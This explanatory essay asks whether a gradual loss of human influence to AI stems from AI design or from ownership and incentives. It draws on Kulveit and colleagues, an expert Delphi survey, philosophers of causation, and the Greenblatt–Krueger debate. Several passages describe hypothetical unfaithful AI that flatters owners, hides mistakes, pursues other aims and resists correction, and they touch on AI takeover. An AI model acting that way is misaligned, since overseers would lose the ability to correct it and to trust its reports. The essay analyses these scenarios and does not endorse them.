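# Is the loss of human influence to AI a technical or a political-economic problem at root?

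## The claim that people could lose influence to AI by degrees

Structural disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's influence over the economy, the state or culture that results from how these systems work. It requires no deliberate seizure of power by people or machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named its best-known form, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as artificial intelligence replaces them step by step. In this scenario, companies, officials and private individuals hand over one task after another because an AI system does it better or more cheaply, and people end up with little say over how their societies run.

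People who take this possibility seriously disagree about its cause. On the technical account, people lose influence mainly because of how AI systems behave. The systems may mislead the people who rely on them, or pursue something slightly different from what those people want. The main remedy is then to change how developers train, build or test the systems. On the political-economic account, the main cause is who owns and controls AI and what the owners gain from its use, so the remedies are changes to ownership, law or collective organization.

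Research budgets and legislative time are limited, so it matters which diagnosis a government accepts. It would fund research into honest, controllable models and write rules for testing them if it accepted the technical account, but put the same effort into taxes, antitrust cases and labour law if it accepted the political-economic one. Either could be a serious mistake, because well-behaved systems might do what a few shareholders ask, and a public that jointly owned its AI might still be unable to control it.

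Companies already sell much of the technology that a gradual loss of human influence to AI would require. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), which brought the idea to a general audience in October, notes that big technology companies seem to release a new AI assistant almost daily, and names Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) observe that AI systems now access the web and email more easily than before and stay within their developers' limits more reliably. These systems still flatter their users more than a person would, and often answer confidently without evidence. Chinese developers give away smaller models, some of which run on a personal computer. People could lose influence as AI comes to do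 tasks well and cheaply enough that nobody needs a person for them. If Sanders and Schneier are right to expect that the full absorption of AI into business and government will take years, if not decades, most of this substitution still lies ahead.

### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that markets, governments and cultures today mostly produce outcomes that people want, or can at least live with. They call the degree to which these systems satisfy what people want "alignment", a word that AI researchers usually reserve for AI systems. They argue that today's alignment has causes, and that those causes could disappear. They do not claim that existing institutions are just, or that they satisfy everyone.

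Some of the causes are explicit, such as when people vote, strike, boycott companies, give to charities and choose what to buy. Others are implicit. Economies, states and cultures have so far needed people's labour and thought to function, so whoever runs them has had to keep people fed, trained and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer in a rich country who can count on finding a cup of coffee, without anyone having to vote for it, because farmers, hauliers and baristas all work for their own pay. She can afford the coffee because she too does paid work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, roughly as one would expect if people produce things for other people.

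Governments also depend on people, as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues attribute part of the growth of responsive government to this need, because rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. Culture depends on people to spread beliefs and customs, so a custom that ruined the community practising it tended to vanish with that community. This loosely limited how harmful a culture could become.

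Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is the more important of the two kinds. It is also easy to miss, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

AI could replace human labour more broadly than earlier machines did. Those machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, but an AI system may both choose the sum and do it. If that becomes true across most cognitive work, there may be no further set of tasks for people to move to. Implicit alignment, which comes from institutions' reliance on human participation, would then weaken directly. Explicit alignment, which people maintain through deliberate actions such as voting and consumer choice, would weaken too. Strikes would put little pressure on an employer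 who could replace the strikers with machines, households without wages would have less to spend on the things they favour, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to nurture its citizens' skills or listen to them.

Two further points make the argument more pessimistic. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as content that exploits psychological weaknesses to hold attention, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The economy, the state and culture also affect one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so weaken political and cultural resistance to replacing more of them.

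Attempts to fix the problem can run into the same difficulty. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The citizens can buy things again, but they now depend on the state while the state depends less and less on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from keeping the economy in line with people's wishes to keeping the state in line with them.

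At the end of the sequence, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters. "Gradual Disempowerment" regards this as an existential catastrophe because it could be permanent and might end in extinction. The paper uses competition to explain why nobody stops the process. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses business to a faster rival, and a country that forgoes AI loses ground to one that uses it.

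These steps are not equally well supported. The claim that states and employers have depended on people, and that this dependence gave people leverage, is historical and has a large literature behind it. The later steps are forecasts. They require that nothing else replaces implicit alignment, and that competition is strong enough to override the wish of almost everyone involved to keep some control. Kulveit and colleagues support these forecasts with mechanisms and historical parallels, but do not estimate how strong the pressures would be. The machine-learning conference ICML published a version as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which is a fair label because the paper presents an argument without experimental evidence.

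### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment that differ greatly in severity. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth and comforts while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work, and digital media spread traditional knowledge further than before, yet these cultures remain marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position, lively and well supplied but with little influence on the direction of the wider culture.

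In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI-run businesses might, for example, outbid households for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing could then become unaffordable while entertainment was nearly free.

The milder outcome is harder to detect because output would grow, incomes might rise with it, and the usual economic statistics would look good. It is also harder to condemn. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a culture in which AI produces most of the content is not obviously bad in itself, but they object that people would be much less able to change course if it became bad.

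### Where the argument puts the blame

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could keep losing influence to AI even while each system successfully does what its operator asked. Faulty software is therefore not enough to explain the process, and the paper does not attribute it to a single cause. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. This puts them at odds with much technical safety work, which aims at single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably does what one principal wants (a principal is whoever an agent is meant to act for).

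Greedy owners are only part of the cause. Kulveit and colleagues list companies that resist regulation for the sake of future profits alongside states that compete for strategic advantage and private individuals who want intimate relationships with AI to carry less stigma. None of these needs to intend the overall result, or even notice it. Kulveit and colleagues also note that existing debate often focuses on power passing to a small group of humans, and they ask readers to consider that much of it might pass to AI systems, at the expense of people generally.

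Kulveit and colleagues propose both political and technical remedies, including legal requirements for human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and basic research into how a whole society of people and machines could stay responsive to human wishes. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the temptation to evade a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. They state that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this gradual loss of influence.

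### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available picture of expert opinion. It reports a Delphi study that recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, participants give anonymous ratings, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks. One was power centralization, meaning that AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful systems, and distributes the benefits unfairly.

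Power centralization came fourth in severity, at 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means little. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030 at 18 percent if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 11 percent with pragmatic countermeasures. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or a lock-in of authoritarian rule. When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

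The percentages deserve some caution because participants rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and just 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

Power centralization, one of the risks the experts ranked, means that some people gain at the expense of others. The closest risk to a loss of influence by people in general was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which was not in the top five for either severity or concern. The results therefore show that specialists take the concentration of power very seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about the wider scenario of Kulveit and colleagues. Saeri and colleagues cite that scenario when they discuss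 why some risks stay high despite countermeasures. They argue that technical safeguards inside a model cannot resolve such structural dynamics, which they assign to competition policy, labour protections and governance. This is their interpretation of the results, as they did not ask the panel which remedies would work.

### The main positions

Some AI safety researchers doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate problem. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that its most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, where a few people gain most of the influence that others lose. He guesses that all humans losing power even though technical alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes very rough, but he raises the serious objection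 that the original argument is too abstract to show how heads of state and AI company leaders would lose control.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar view in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), and his priorities reflect that diagnosis. He ranks AI representatives that faithfully serve individual people near the top, as well as rules that would require AI companies to let outsiders customize their models. Redistributing wealth and defending democracy seem good to him, but he considers them a less productive use of effort for now.

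Other writers put incentives and ownership first. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI makes ordinary workers unnecessary, powerful actors will lose their reason to care about them. They want to change those incentives before that happens. Sanders and Schneier separate AI's technological problems from its "capitalism problems". In their example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or let the practice's managers give her five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. They say the outcome depends on market incentives, and they ask for higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement and company duties that extend beyond majority shareholders. In a companion essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that market incentives co-opted two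 laboratories whose founders had promised to develop AI in humanity's interest.

Kulveit and colleagues hold that institutions themselves can drift away from human influence. They share the political-economic writers' concern with incentives and accept that misaligned AI would make matters worse. But they think the process could happen without misaligned AI or owners scheming for power, so they expect it to continue if remedies address only one or the other.

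## What it takes for a cause to be the root

"Root cause" has at least four meanings. Suppose bad wiring in a house short-circuits and ignites a stack of papers. The root cause could be the first event in the chain, perhaps an electrician's mistake thirty years earlier. It could be a condition without which the effect would not occur, such as the oxygen in the room. It could be the factor that best explains differences between cases. If every house in the street has the same bad wiring, the papers explain why this one burned. Or it could be the factor whose change would most reliably prevent the effect. Here that might be the lack of a sprinkler, even though that lack did not start the fire.

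People who argue about the root of human influence loss to AI often mean different things by "root". Schneier and Sanders write that market incentives co-opted two well-intentioned laboratories, which places those incentives earlier in the causal chain than the design of any model. Their example of the doctor's AI assistant is about what explains differences between cases, because the technology stays the same and the managers' choices vary. Davidson makes a claim about necessary conditions when he argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. Greenblatt asks where more work would do the most good, so proof that greedy owners started the process would not refute him.

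Several of these claims can be true at once. Managers' incentives may explain why one medical practice dismisses its doctors and another keeps them, even if faithful AI representatives would be the most effective protection for both. The first meaning is the least helpful for choosing a remedy, since either camp can always point to an earlier cause. For example, companies trained the models because investors expected a return, and investors expected one because researchers had already built something promising.

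### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), used a fire of this kind to work out what people mean when they name a cause. Experts who blame a short circuit know that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the fire. An overturned oil stove could also have burned the house, and the short circuit would not have burned it without flammable material nearby or with a sprinkler in the right place. The short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have produced the fire without the short circuit.

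Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The effect occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, where A is the short circuit, X is the other conditions in its set, and Y is any other set of conditions that would have been enough.

Every member of the set can be called a cause, so singling one out requires a further choice. Mackie explains this choice with the idea of a causal field, the range of cases within which someone looks for a difference. If a doctor asks why a man developed skin cancer this year and not earlier, a dose of radiation may be the answer. If she asks why he developed it when other men exposed to radiation did not, the radiation cannot be the answer, because they all received it.

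The apparent cause of people's loss of influence to AI also depends on which cases are compared, so each camp can support its answer by choosing the comparison. Someone who asks why people have less influence now than in 1990 will probably look at what AI systems have become able to do. If the question is why workers lost influence at one firm but kept it at another with the same software, they will look at owners, contracts and law.

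Mackie also discusses Smith and Jones, who commit a crime. If they had not, the head of their gang would have sent others to do it. Smith and Jones caused the crime, yet stopping them would not have prevented it. Mackie allows that the existence of the gang may be a deeper cause. An employer that replaces its staff because a rival would otherwise undercut it may be in a similar position, so a government that knows who took a step may still not know how to prevent it. *Mackie Remixed* (2007) defends Mackie's account as the best treatment of cases like that of Smith and Jones, although it proposes a dramatic revision to repair other weaknesses.

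### Changing one factor and holding the rest fixed

The philosopher James Woodward's test for causation comes closer to the fourth meaning, the factor whose change would prevent the effect. Under this test, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). A barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it, because pushing the needle down wouldn't bring on a storm.

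An intervention has to meet four conditions. It alone must set the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as a pill does when patients recover because they expect it to work. It must not itself result from something that affects Y by another route. And it must leave Y's other causes as they were. The effect of changing X from x′ to x is then

Y(x, B) − Y(x′, B),

where B is the background, meaning the values of all the other causes.

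Political reforms rarely meet these conditions. Suppose a government takes over an AI company and people's influence then recovers. The new managers may have retrained the models, so that the design changed along with the owner. The voters who elected that government may also have won stronger labour laws. The recovery alone would not show that ownership had been the problem. The same difficulty arises if a company releases a more honest model in the year a new regulator begins work, because either could have caused a recovery.

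The background B matters most when causes interact, as length and width do in determining the area of a rectangle. A field 10 metres long and 6 metres wide covers 60 square metres. Another metre of length would add 6 square metres, and another metre of width would add 10. But no share of the original 60 is due to length alone, because a field without width has no area.

Even an increase in the field's area can't be fully divided between length and width. If the field grows from 10 metres by 6 to 12 metres by 9, its area rises by 48 square metres to 108. The extra length alone would have added 12 square metres, and the extra width alone 30. The other 6 exist only because both dimensions grew, and the geometry gives no basis for assigning them to either one.

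The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick tells us nothing about who contributed more. So a statement that the loss of human influence is "70 percent political" makes sense only if design and ownership contribute separately, like two men each laying bricks.

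Statistics can divide up the variation between cases, but this doesn't show how much changing a cause would change the outcome. Among fields that are all 6 metres wide, length explains every difference in area, yet widening the fields would still enlarge them all. Lewontin made this point about heritability, the share of the variation in a population that geneticists attribute to genes. A trait can have a heritability of 100 percent and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Northcott, who extends this critique, also rejects the analysis of variance as a measure of causal strength, though he thinks a better measure is possible. Likewise, if a few companies owned the leading AI systems in every country, ownership would explain none of the differences between countries, but changing it might still matter a great deal.

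### Four combinations of design and ownership

To see the interaction more easily, imagine a country of a million adults in which AI does nearly all the paid work. The AI systems either serve their owners faithfully or do not. Ownership is either narrow, with a hundred people owning everything, or broad, with each adult holding one equal share that nobody can sell. A share gives its holder a say in what the systems do and part of the income, although real shares often separate the two.

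| | Narrow ownership | Broad ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful AI** | The hundred owners keep influence | All adults can keep influence through their votes |
| **Unfaithful AI** | The owners have legal title but little control, and everyone else has neither | All adults have legal title but little control |

If AI is faithful, a few people own it, and the state cannot or will not overrule them, the other 999,900 adults have only the influence that the owners or the law leave them. The owners might be generous enough for everyone else to live well, but people's comfort would depend on decisions they could not change.

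Faithful AI with broad ownership is the most favourable combination, but it depends on the most assumptions. The million owners need a way of voting that is hard to manipulate, enough understanding of the choices, and some protection for those who lose votes. Even then, they could lose control of events. The philosopher Adam Bales mentions the possibility, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, that widespread use of AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it. This could happen even if every system obeyed its instructions.

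When AI is unfaithful and ownership is narrow, the result depends on how unfaithful the systems are. Owners keep much of their influence if the systems only flatter them or hide small mistakes, but little more than legal title if the systems pursue other aims and resist correction. (Systems that seized power would be what Bales calls AI takeover, which falls outside structural disempowerment.) The rest of the population usually gains nothing from the owners' loss. An exception is a system that refuses its owner's order to falsify an election, which is unfaithful in this narrow sense but protects everyone else.

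If AI is unfaithful and ownership is broad, a million owners vote and the systems do something else. Broad ownership helps only if the owners can discover this and replace the systems. More people might notice a problem, but each has less reason to check than an owner with a one percent stake.

Most adults keep real influence if AI is faithful and its ownership is broad, but not if either condition is missing. Making AI faithful therefore secures their influence where ownership is already broad, but makes no difference where ownership is narrow. Likewise, broadening ownership helps only where AI is already faithful. By Woodward's test, both are causes, and the effect of each depends entirely on the other.

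Much of the disagreement between the camps may come from this dependence. Someone who expects companies to make AI faithful anyway will see ownership as the root, while someone who expects democratic politics to keep the owners in check will see design as the root. They could agree about all four combinations and disagree only about which one will occur.

If AI is unfaithful and ownership is concentrated, fixing only one of these problems does nothing for most people. Mackie describes a similar case, in which lightning and a tramp's burning cigarette butt hit the straw in a barn at the same place and time. Either would have been enough to start the fire, and he observes that people hesitate to call either one the cause.

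### Substitution does harm in every combination

The thought experiment assumed that AI does nearly all the paid work. Without that assumption, the bad combinations are less bad. The hundred owners need nurses, engineers and police officers, who can refuse to cooperate. If the systems are unfaithful, enough people still know how to do the work without them.

If we restore the assumption, even faithful AI with broad ownership has a weakness. Citizens have votes and an income, but nobody needs their work, so a minority that loses every vote can no longer put pressure on the majority by going on strike. People who no longer do a job may also forget what they need to know to judge how well a machine does it. Strong constitutional rights and good public education might make up for much of this, so the harm is likely but not certain.

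Substitution is neither a design flaw nor a rule of ownership. A system that does a job well and cheaply is what its developers wanted, and a workers' cooperative could automate its work as thoroughly as a private company. Yet both camps tend to treat substitution as part of their own account. Drago and Laine treat it mainly as a change in powerful people's incentives. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson values the structural argument as a way of looking at misalignment and power concentration. He also praises its point about culture, which depends on neither. Once AI makes human labour obsolete, a fashion that leaves its followers unfit for work might spread freely, regardless of who owns the AI systems or how well they follow instructions.

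Mackie's causal field helps explain why substitution is easy to overlook. Anyone who asks which societies will keep their influence once AI does the work is already treating substitution as part of the field, like the radiation that all the men in his example received.

Whether substitution is the root depends on what "root" means. Substitution is necessary for gradual disempowerment, though partly because the definition already includes it. If countries all adopted AI at a similar pace, substitution would explain few of the differences between them. It also looks like an unpromising thing to try to change if Kulveit and colleagues are right that limits on AI's influence will mostly be stopgaps. A government could accept that substitution is necessary for the problem and still spend most of its effort elsewhere.

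### LaCroix's argument that alignment is a governance problem

The philosopher Travis LaCroix tries to settle the matter more systematically in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which can arise when one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who has different aims or knows more. He concludes that AI can be misaligned along three axes. The objectives axis concerns whether a system's formal target matches what its principals want. The information axis concerns whether they can observe, understand and verify what it does, and the principals axis concerns whose wishes count.

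Predictive policing can go wrong on all three. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so the software sends more patrols there. Developers and police know more about the model than residents do, and the residents who bear the consequences have the least power to correct it.

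LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that improving one does not guarantee improving the others, though he accepts that they can affect each other in practice. For example, giving more people a say can make it harder to define what the system should aim at. In the thought experiment, faithfulness corresponds roughly to the objectives and information axes, and ownership to part of the principals axis. If LaCroix is right about the interaction, a country that broadened ownership might make its AI less faithful, and nobody could change one while holding the other fixed, as Woodward's test requires.

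LaCroix infers from the three axes that technical design alone cannot solve alignment, and that institutions have to manage it continuously. Regulators and liability law would constrain objectives; audits and incident reports would spread information; and public consultation and democratic oversight would widen the set of principals. He concludes that alignment is primarily a socio-political problem.

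The inference is sound up to the conclusion that design has limits. Better training cannot settle whether a company's model should favour its investors or the people living next to its data centre. Somebody has to decide, and the rules about who decides are a matter of governance.

But the argument doesn't support the word "primarily". If misalignment can arise separately on each axis, purely institutional solutions fail for the same reason as purely technical ones. LaCroix relies on this himself when he objects that, even if people agreed on a fair procedure for setting AI's objectives, the targets might still be imperfect and the systems still opaque. An audit law achieves little if the auditors cannot interpret the model, and he accepts that there may be no feasible way to verify some highly complex systems.

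LaCroix could rightly reply that every technical remedy also needs governance, because engineers work inside institutions that fund and check them. But the same is true of bridge building, and few people would say that a bridge collapse caused by metal fatigue was political at root. His argument shows that governance is necessary but doesn't compare remedies, so it leaves open which change would most reliably prevent a loss of influence.

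LaCroix's "scaling hypothesis" also favors neither answer. He proposes that alignment becomes harder as systems grow more general, spread to more uses and affect a wider variety of people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has a precise goal and few direct stakeholders. His reasons are that systems become more opaque and that disagreements between people multiply. The opacity makes technical work harder, and the disagreements make politics harder.

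Substitution has no clear place on the three axes, which describe how well a system serves the people who use it or are affected by it. A worker whose employer no longer needs her has lost leverage even if the system has the right target, hides nothing and takes account of her interests.

### What a specified mechanism would need

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objected that the gradual scenarios leave their social mechanisms unspecified. He examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that in both, feedback only makes matters worse and people move towards disaster without much resistance.

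Jedlička lists processes that could slow or reverse the loss of human influence, or make it differ between countries. People may organize against AI, as English textile workers did against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they demanded rules on its use. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could lead to different outcomes from those in the United States. People may also react to the effects they expect from AI before those effects occur. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

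In terms of Mackie's fire example, Jedlička's complaint is that the gradual scenarios describe the wiring and the papers but pay too little attention to whether there is a sprinkler. This is reasonable, because a set of conditions is sufficient only if nothing present would interrupt its effect. His evidence that something would interrupt the loss of human influence is weaker. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. He also leaves the conditions under which each of his mechanisms would become decisive to future research. His paper widens the range of plausible futures but does not show which is likely.

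*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, 2026) outlines a sequence that a fuller account would have to explain: people transfer important decisions to AI, their meaningful agency erodes, they lose any realistic way of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each transition needs its own argument. Showing that people delegate decisions does not establish the later steps, because people may keep both the right and the practical ability to take those decisions back.

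Anyone proposing a mechanism should specify who takes each step, what they gain, what would push in the other direction, and at what point that resistance would fail. They should also specify what observation would count against the mechanism. Suppose a city lets AI decide welfare claims because this costs less than employing staff. Experienced officers leave, and after some years too few remain to decide claims by hand. The council then cannot suspend the system even if voters ask it to. Appeals, a union or a rule that the office must keep trained staff in reserve could interrupt this process.

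This version predicts that a city will need longer to return to human decisions as its trained staff shrinks. If cities with hardly any officers left could still switch back within weeks, the mechanism would be wrong. This version also allows a fair comparison of remedies. Some cities could keep a trained reserve, some could buy a system with reasoning that officers can follow, and some could own the system outright. Researchers could then see which councils were still able to overrule the system.

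## Whether AI that faithfully serves each user would be enough

Suppose developers solve single-single alignment, so that each AI system reliably does what its principal wants. Kulveit and colleagues think people could still lose their influence. Greenblatt disputed this in 2025, soon after their paper appeared, and several of its co-authors answered him. Combined with Davidson's notes and an older idea of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, his case is the strongest form of the technical account:

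1. Developers can make capable AI faithful to a principal at little extra cost.
2. People with power will ask such an AI whether they are about to lose it.
3. The AI will give them an accurate answer.
4. Self-interest will make them act on the answer.
5. People with faithful AI can compete about as well as anyone else, including an AI that answers to nobody.

If all five are true, at least some people keep control.

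Christiano called the last premise the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument in game theory in which one player copies another's winning strategy. He assumed that if an unfaithful AI had a plan for gaining influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources and a faithful AI could follow a version of it and gain about as much. For example, if an unfaithful AI would get rich by building solar farms, a faithful one could build them for its owner, who would decide later how to spend the money. Without this assumption, the argument has a gap, because people could see the loss coming, resist it and still be outcompeted.

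### Whether faithful AI is cheap

Making a system faithful can take extra money or time, or reduce its performance. Researchers call this the "alignment tax". Greenblatt's claim applied only if the tax was small, which David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and co-author of the original paper, thought unrealistic. Even if a system is faithful, its owner can't responsibly trust it without evidence, and good evidence may be extremely expensive. Firms that don't wait for that evidence will get ahead of those that do.

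Krueger also imagined an obedient AI that offers to build its owner a successor. The successor would beat every rival but have only a 90 percent chance of being faithful. An owner who expects to lose otherwise might well accept. If the owner accepts seven such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was faithful falls to 48 percent.

Greenblatt replied that people might have to pay the tax only once. He imagined two AI companies, one of which wants its people to stay in charge while the other doesn't care. Either may be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely, so each has an even chance of winning. If the careful company stops for a month to work on alignment, it wins only if it was more than a month ahead, which has a probability of one third. If the month's work has a 50 percent chance of success, the careful company's people end up in charge with probability

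1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6,

compared with 1/2 if faithfulness were free. Greenblatt accepted that this is much worse. But he described it as an ordinary failure to align AI, at a company that had tried and lost or at one that had never cared, and didn't think "gradual disempowerment" was a good name for it.

Whether the tax recurs could matter more than its size. If one of two equally wealthy groups gives up a tenth of its wealth and then grows as fast as the other, it permanently keeps 47 percent of their combined wealth. If it instead loses nothing at the start but grows by 9 percent a year while the other grows by 10, its share falls to 29 percent after a century and about 1 percent after five centuries.

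In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gives a reason to expect that alignment would need to be solved only once. Millions of reasonably faithful AI systems could do alignment research at more than a hundred times human speed, and each improvement would make the next round of research more trustworthy, so a moderate level of unfaithfulness would not last long. But he also suggests that alignment could become harder as systems become more intelligent and their work more complex, so that even an enormous research effort never quite catches up. Both are conjectures, and the first premise depends on which is right.

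### Whether people would ask

Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that powerful people would never ask an AI whether a new arrangement will leave them powerless. Shareholders, board members and ministers have an obvious interest in the answer, and asking takes almost no effort. They wouldn't need a personal AI representative, since any system that gave honest advice would do.

Krueger answered that advice takes too long. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that waits hours or weeks for its people to decide carefully will lose to one that doesn't. He expects leaders who pause to be replaced by ones who care most about immediate survival. These leaders will feel powerful even as they hand over more decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He calls aligning AI to its users "Phase 1". In Phase 2, owners let their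 systems act autonomously because owners who insist on being consulted fall behind.

As Greenblatt noted, this objection partly misses his point. He expects AI to run most organizations and does not object to that. People need only ask now and then whether the arrangement still leaves them in control, and a shareholder who asks once a year hardly slows the company down. Getting an answer is quick, but if the answer is that a law must change or that ten rival companies must agree to something, people have to understand the proposal, argue about it and persuade others, which may take months however fast the AI is.

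Some leaders may not want good advice. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author, asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers when better ones are available.

### Whether the answer would help

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called this pattern the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't make them wise. Someone may want to keep a cherished belief, avoid rocking the boat or not think too hard about a subject. An AI that respected those wishes would be serving them faithfully even if they ended up miserable or dead.

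Byrnes criticized the inference that if someone is unhappy with an outcome they could have changed, their AI must have failed them. This inference makes the technical account look safer than it is. People's preferences conflict, especially between the present and the future, so no assistant can satisfy all of them. Which preference wins may depend on which consequence the AI happens to emphasize.

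Developers could design AI to give more weight to the preferences a person would endorse on reflection. Byrnes thought this would help, but noted that the wisdom would then come from the developers. Such a system would also change its users' minds by design, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users are in control. He argued both sides at length without settling on one.

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt proposes a compromise in which an AI adviser tells people when they seem to be making a mistake by their own standards, or might change their minds if they thought longer. People who don't want such advice could switch it off. This respects their freedom, although those who most need the advice may be the most likely to refuse it.

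Governments and companies may also restrict what the AI can say. Kulveit imagined a system that politely confirms that its user is losing influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then declines to discuss how to destabilize the government, because that is illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

Duvenaud made a similar point on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help people build bombs, but a government that can prevent this can also prevent AI from helping them organize a very effective protest. Duvenaud fears that officials would have systems that do whatever they ask, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions". He still considers advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope.

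Commercial pressure could have a similar effect. Davidson describes a market in which users prefer flattery and companies stop selling truthful AI because its answers make the companies look bad. If executives won't admit this even to themselves, they may lack honest advice too. He doubts it would go this far, because AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, this accuracy may carry over to other questions, and a company's own employees have good reasons to want the truth.

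His doubt is reasonable for engineering or accounting, where mistakes soon become obvious. It is weaker for questions like whether a law passed this year will leave voters without influence in twenty years, because nobody can check the answer before it matters. People will also have access to different AI advisers. The head of an AI company can have her engineers build an unrestricted one, while a nurse has to use whatever is on sale.

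### Whether self-interest would be enough

Greenblatt's argument requires people to protect their own interests, but not to cooperate or act for the common good. Each shareholder wants to keep her power and will vote against a plan that would take it away. Company heads won't put an AI in charge with a mission that overrides their authority, because they can foresee losing control. If a few organizations escape their owners' control anyway, courts and other organizations can contain them.

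Davidson cannot see, concretely, how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories would all lose power if alignment were solved. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he estimates that dozens of people control them. Each of these people could have a truthful assistant that warns of disaster. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect retaliation, which makes agreements easier to keep.

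Kulveit denies that dozens of people control these organizations. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister is often closer to a servant of the organization than to its master. She keeps her money and status as long as she helps the company grow or keeps the state strong. He therefore expects organizations to align their AI with their own interests, which may differ from those of their nominal heads. His example is the British tax authority, which descends from customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. The king once had a lot of control over customs and could spend the revenue. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in which taxes are collected or how the money is spent.

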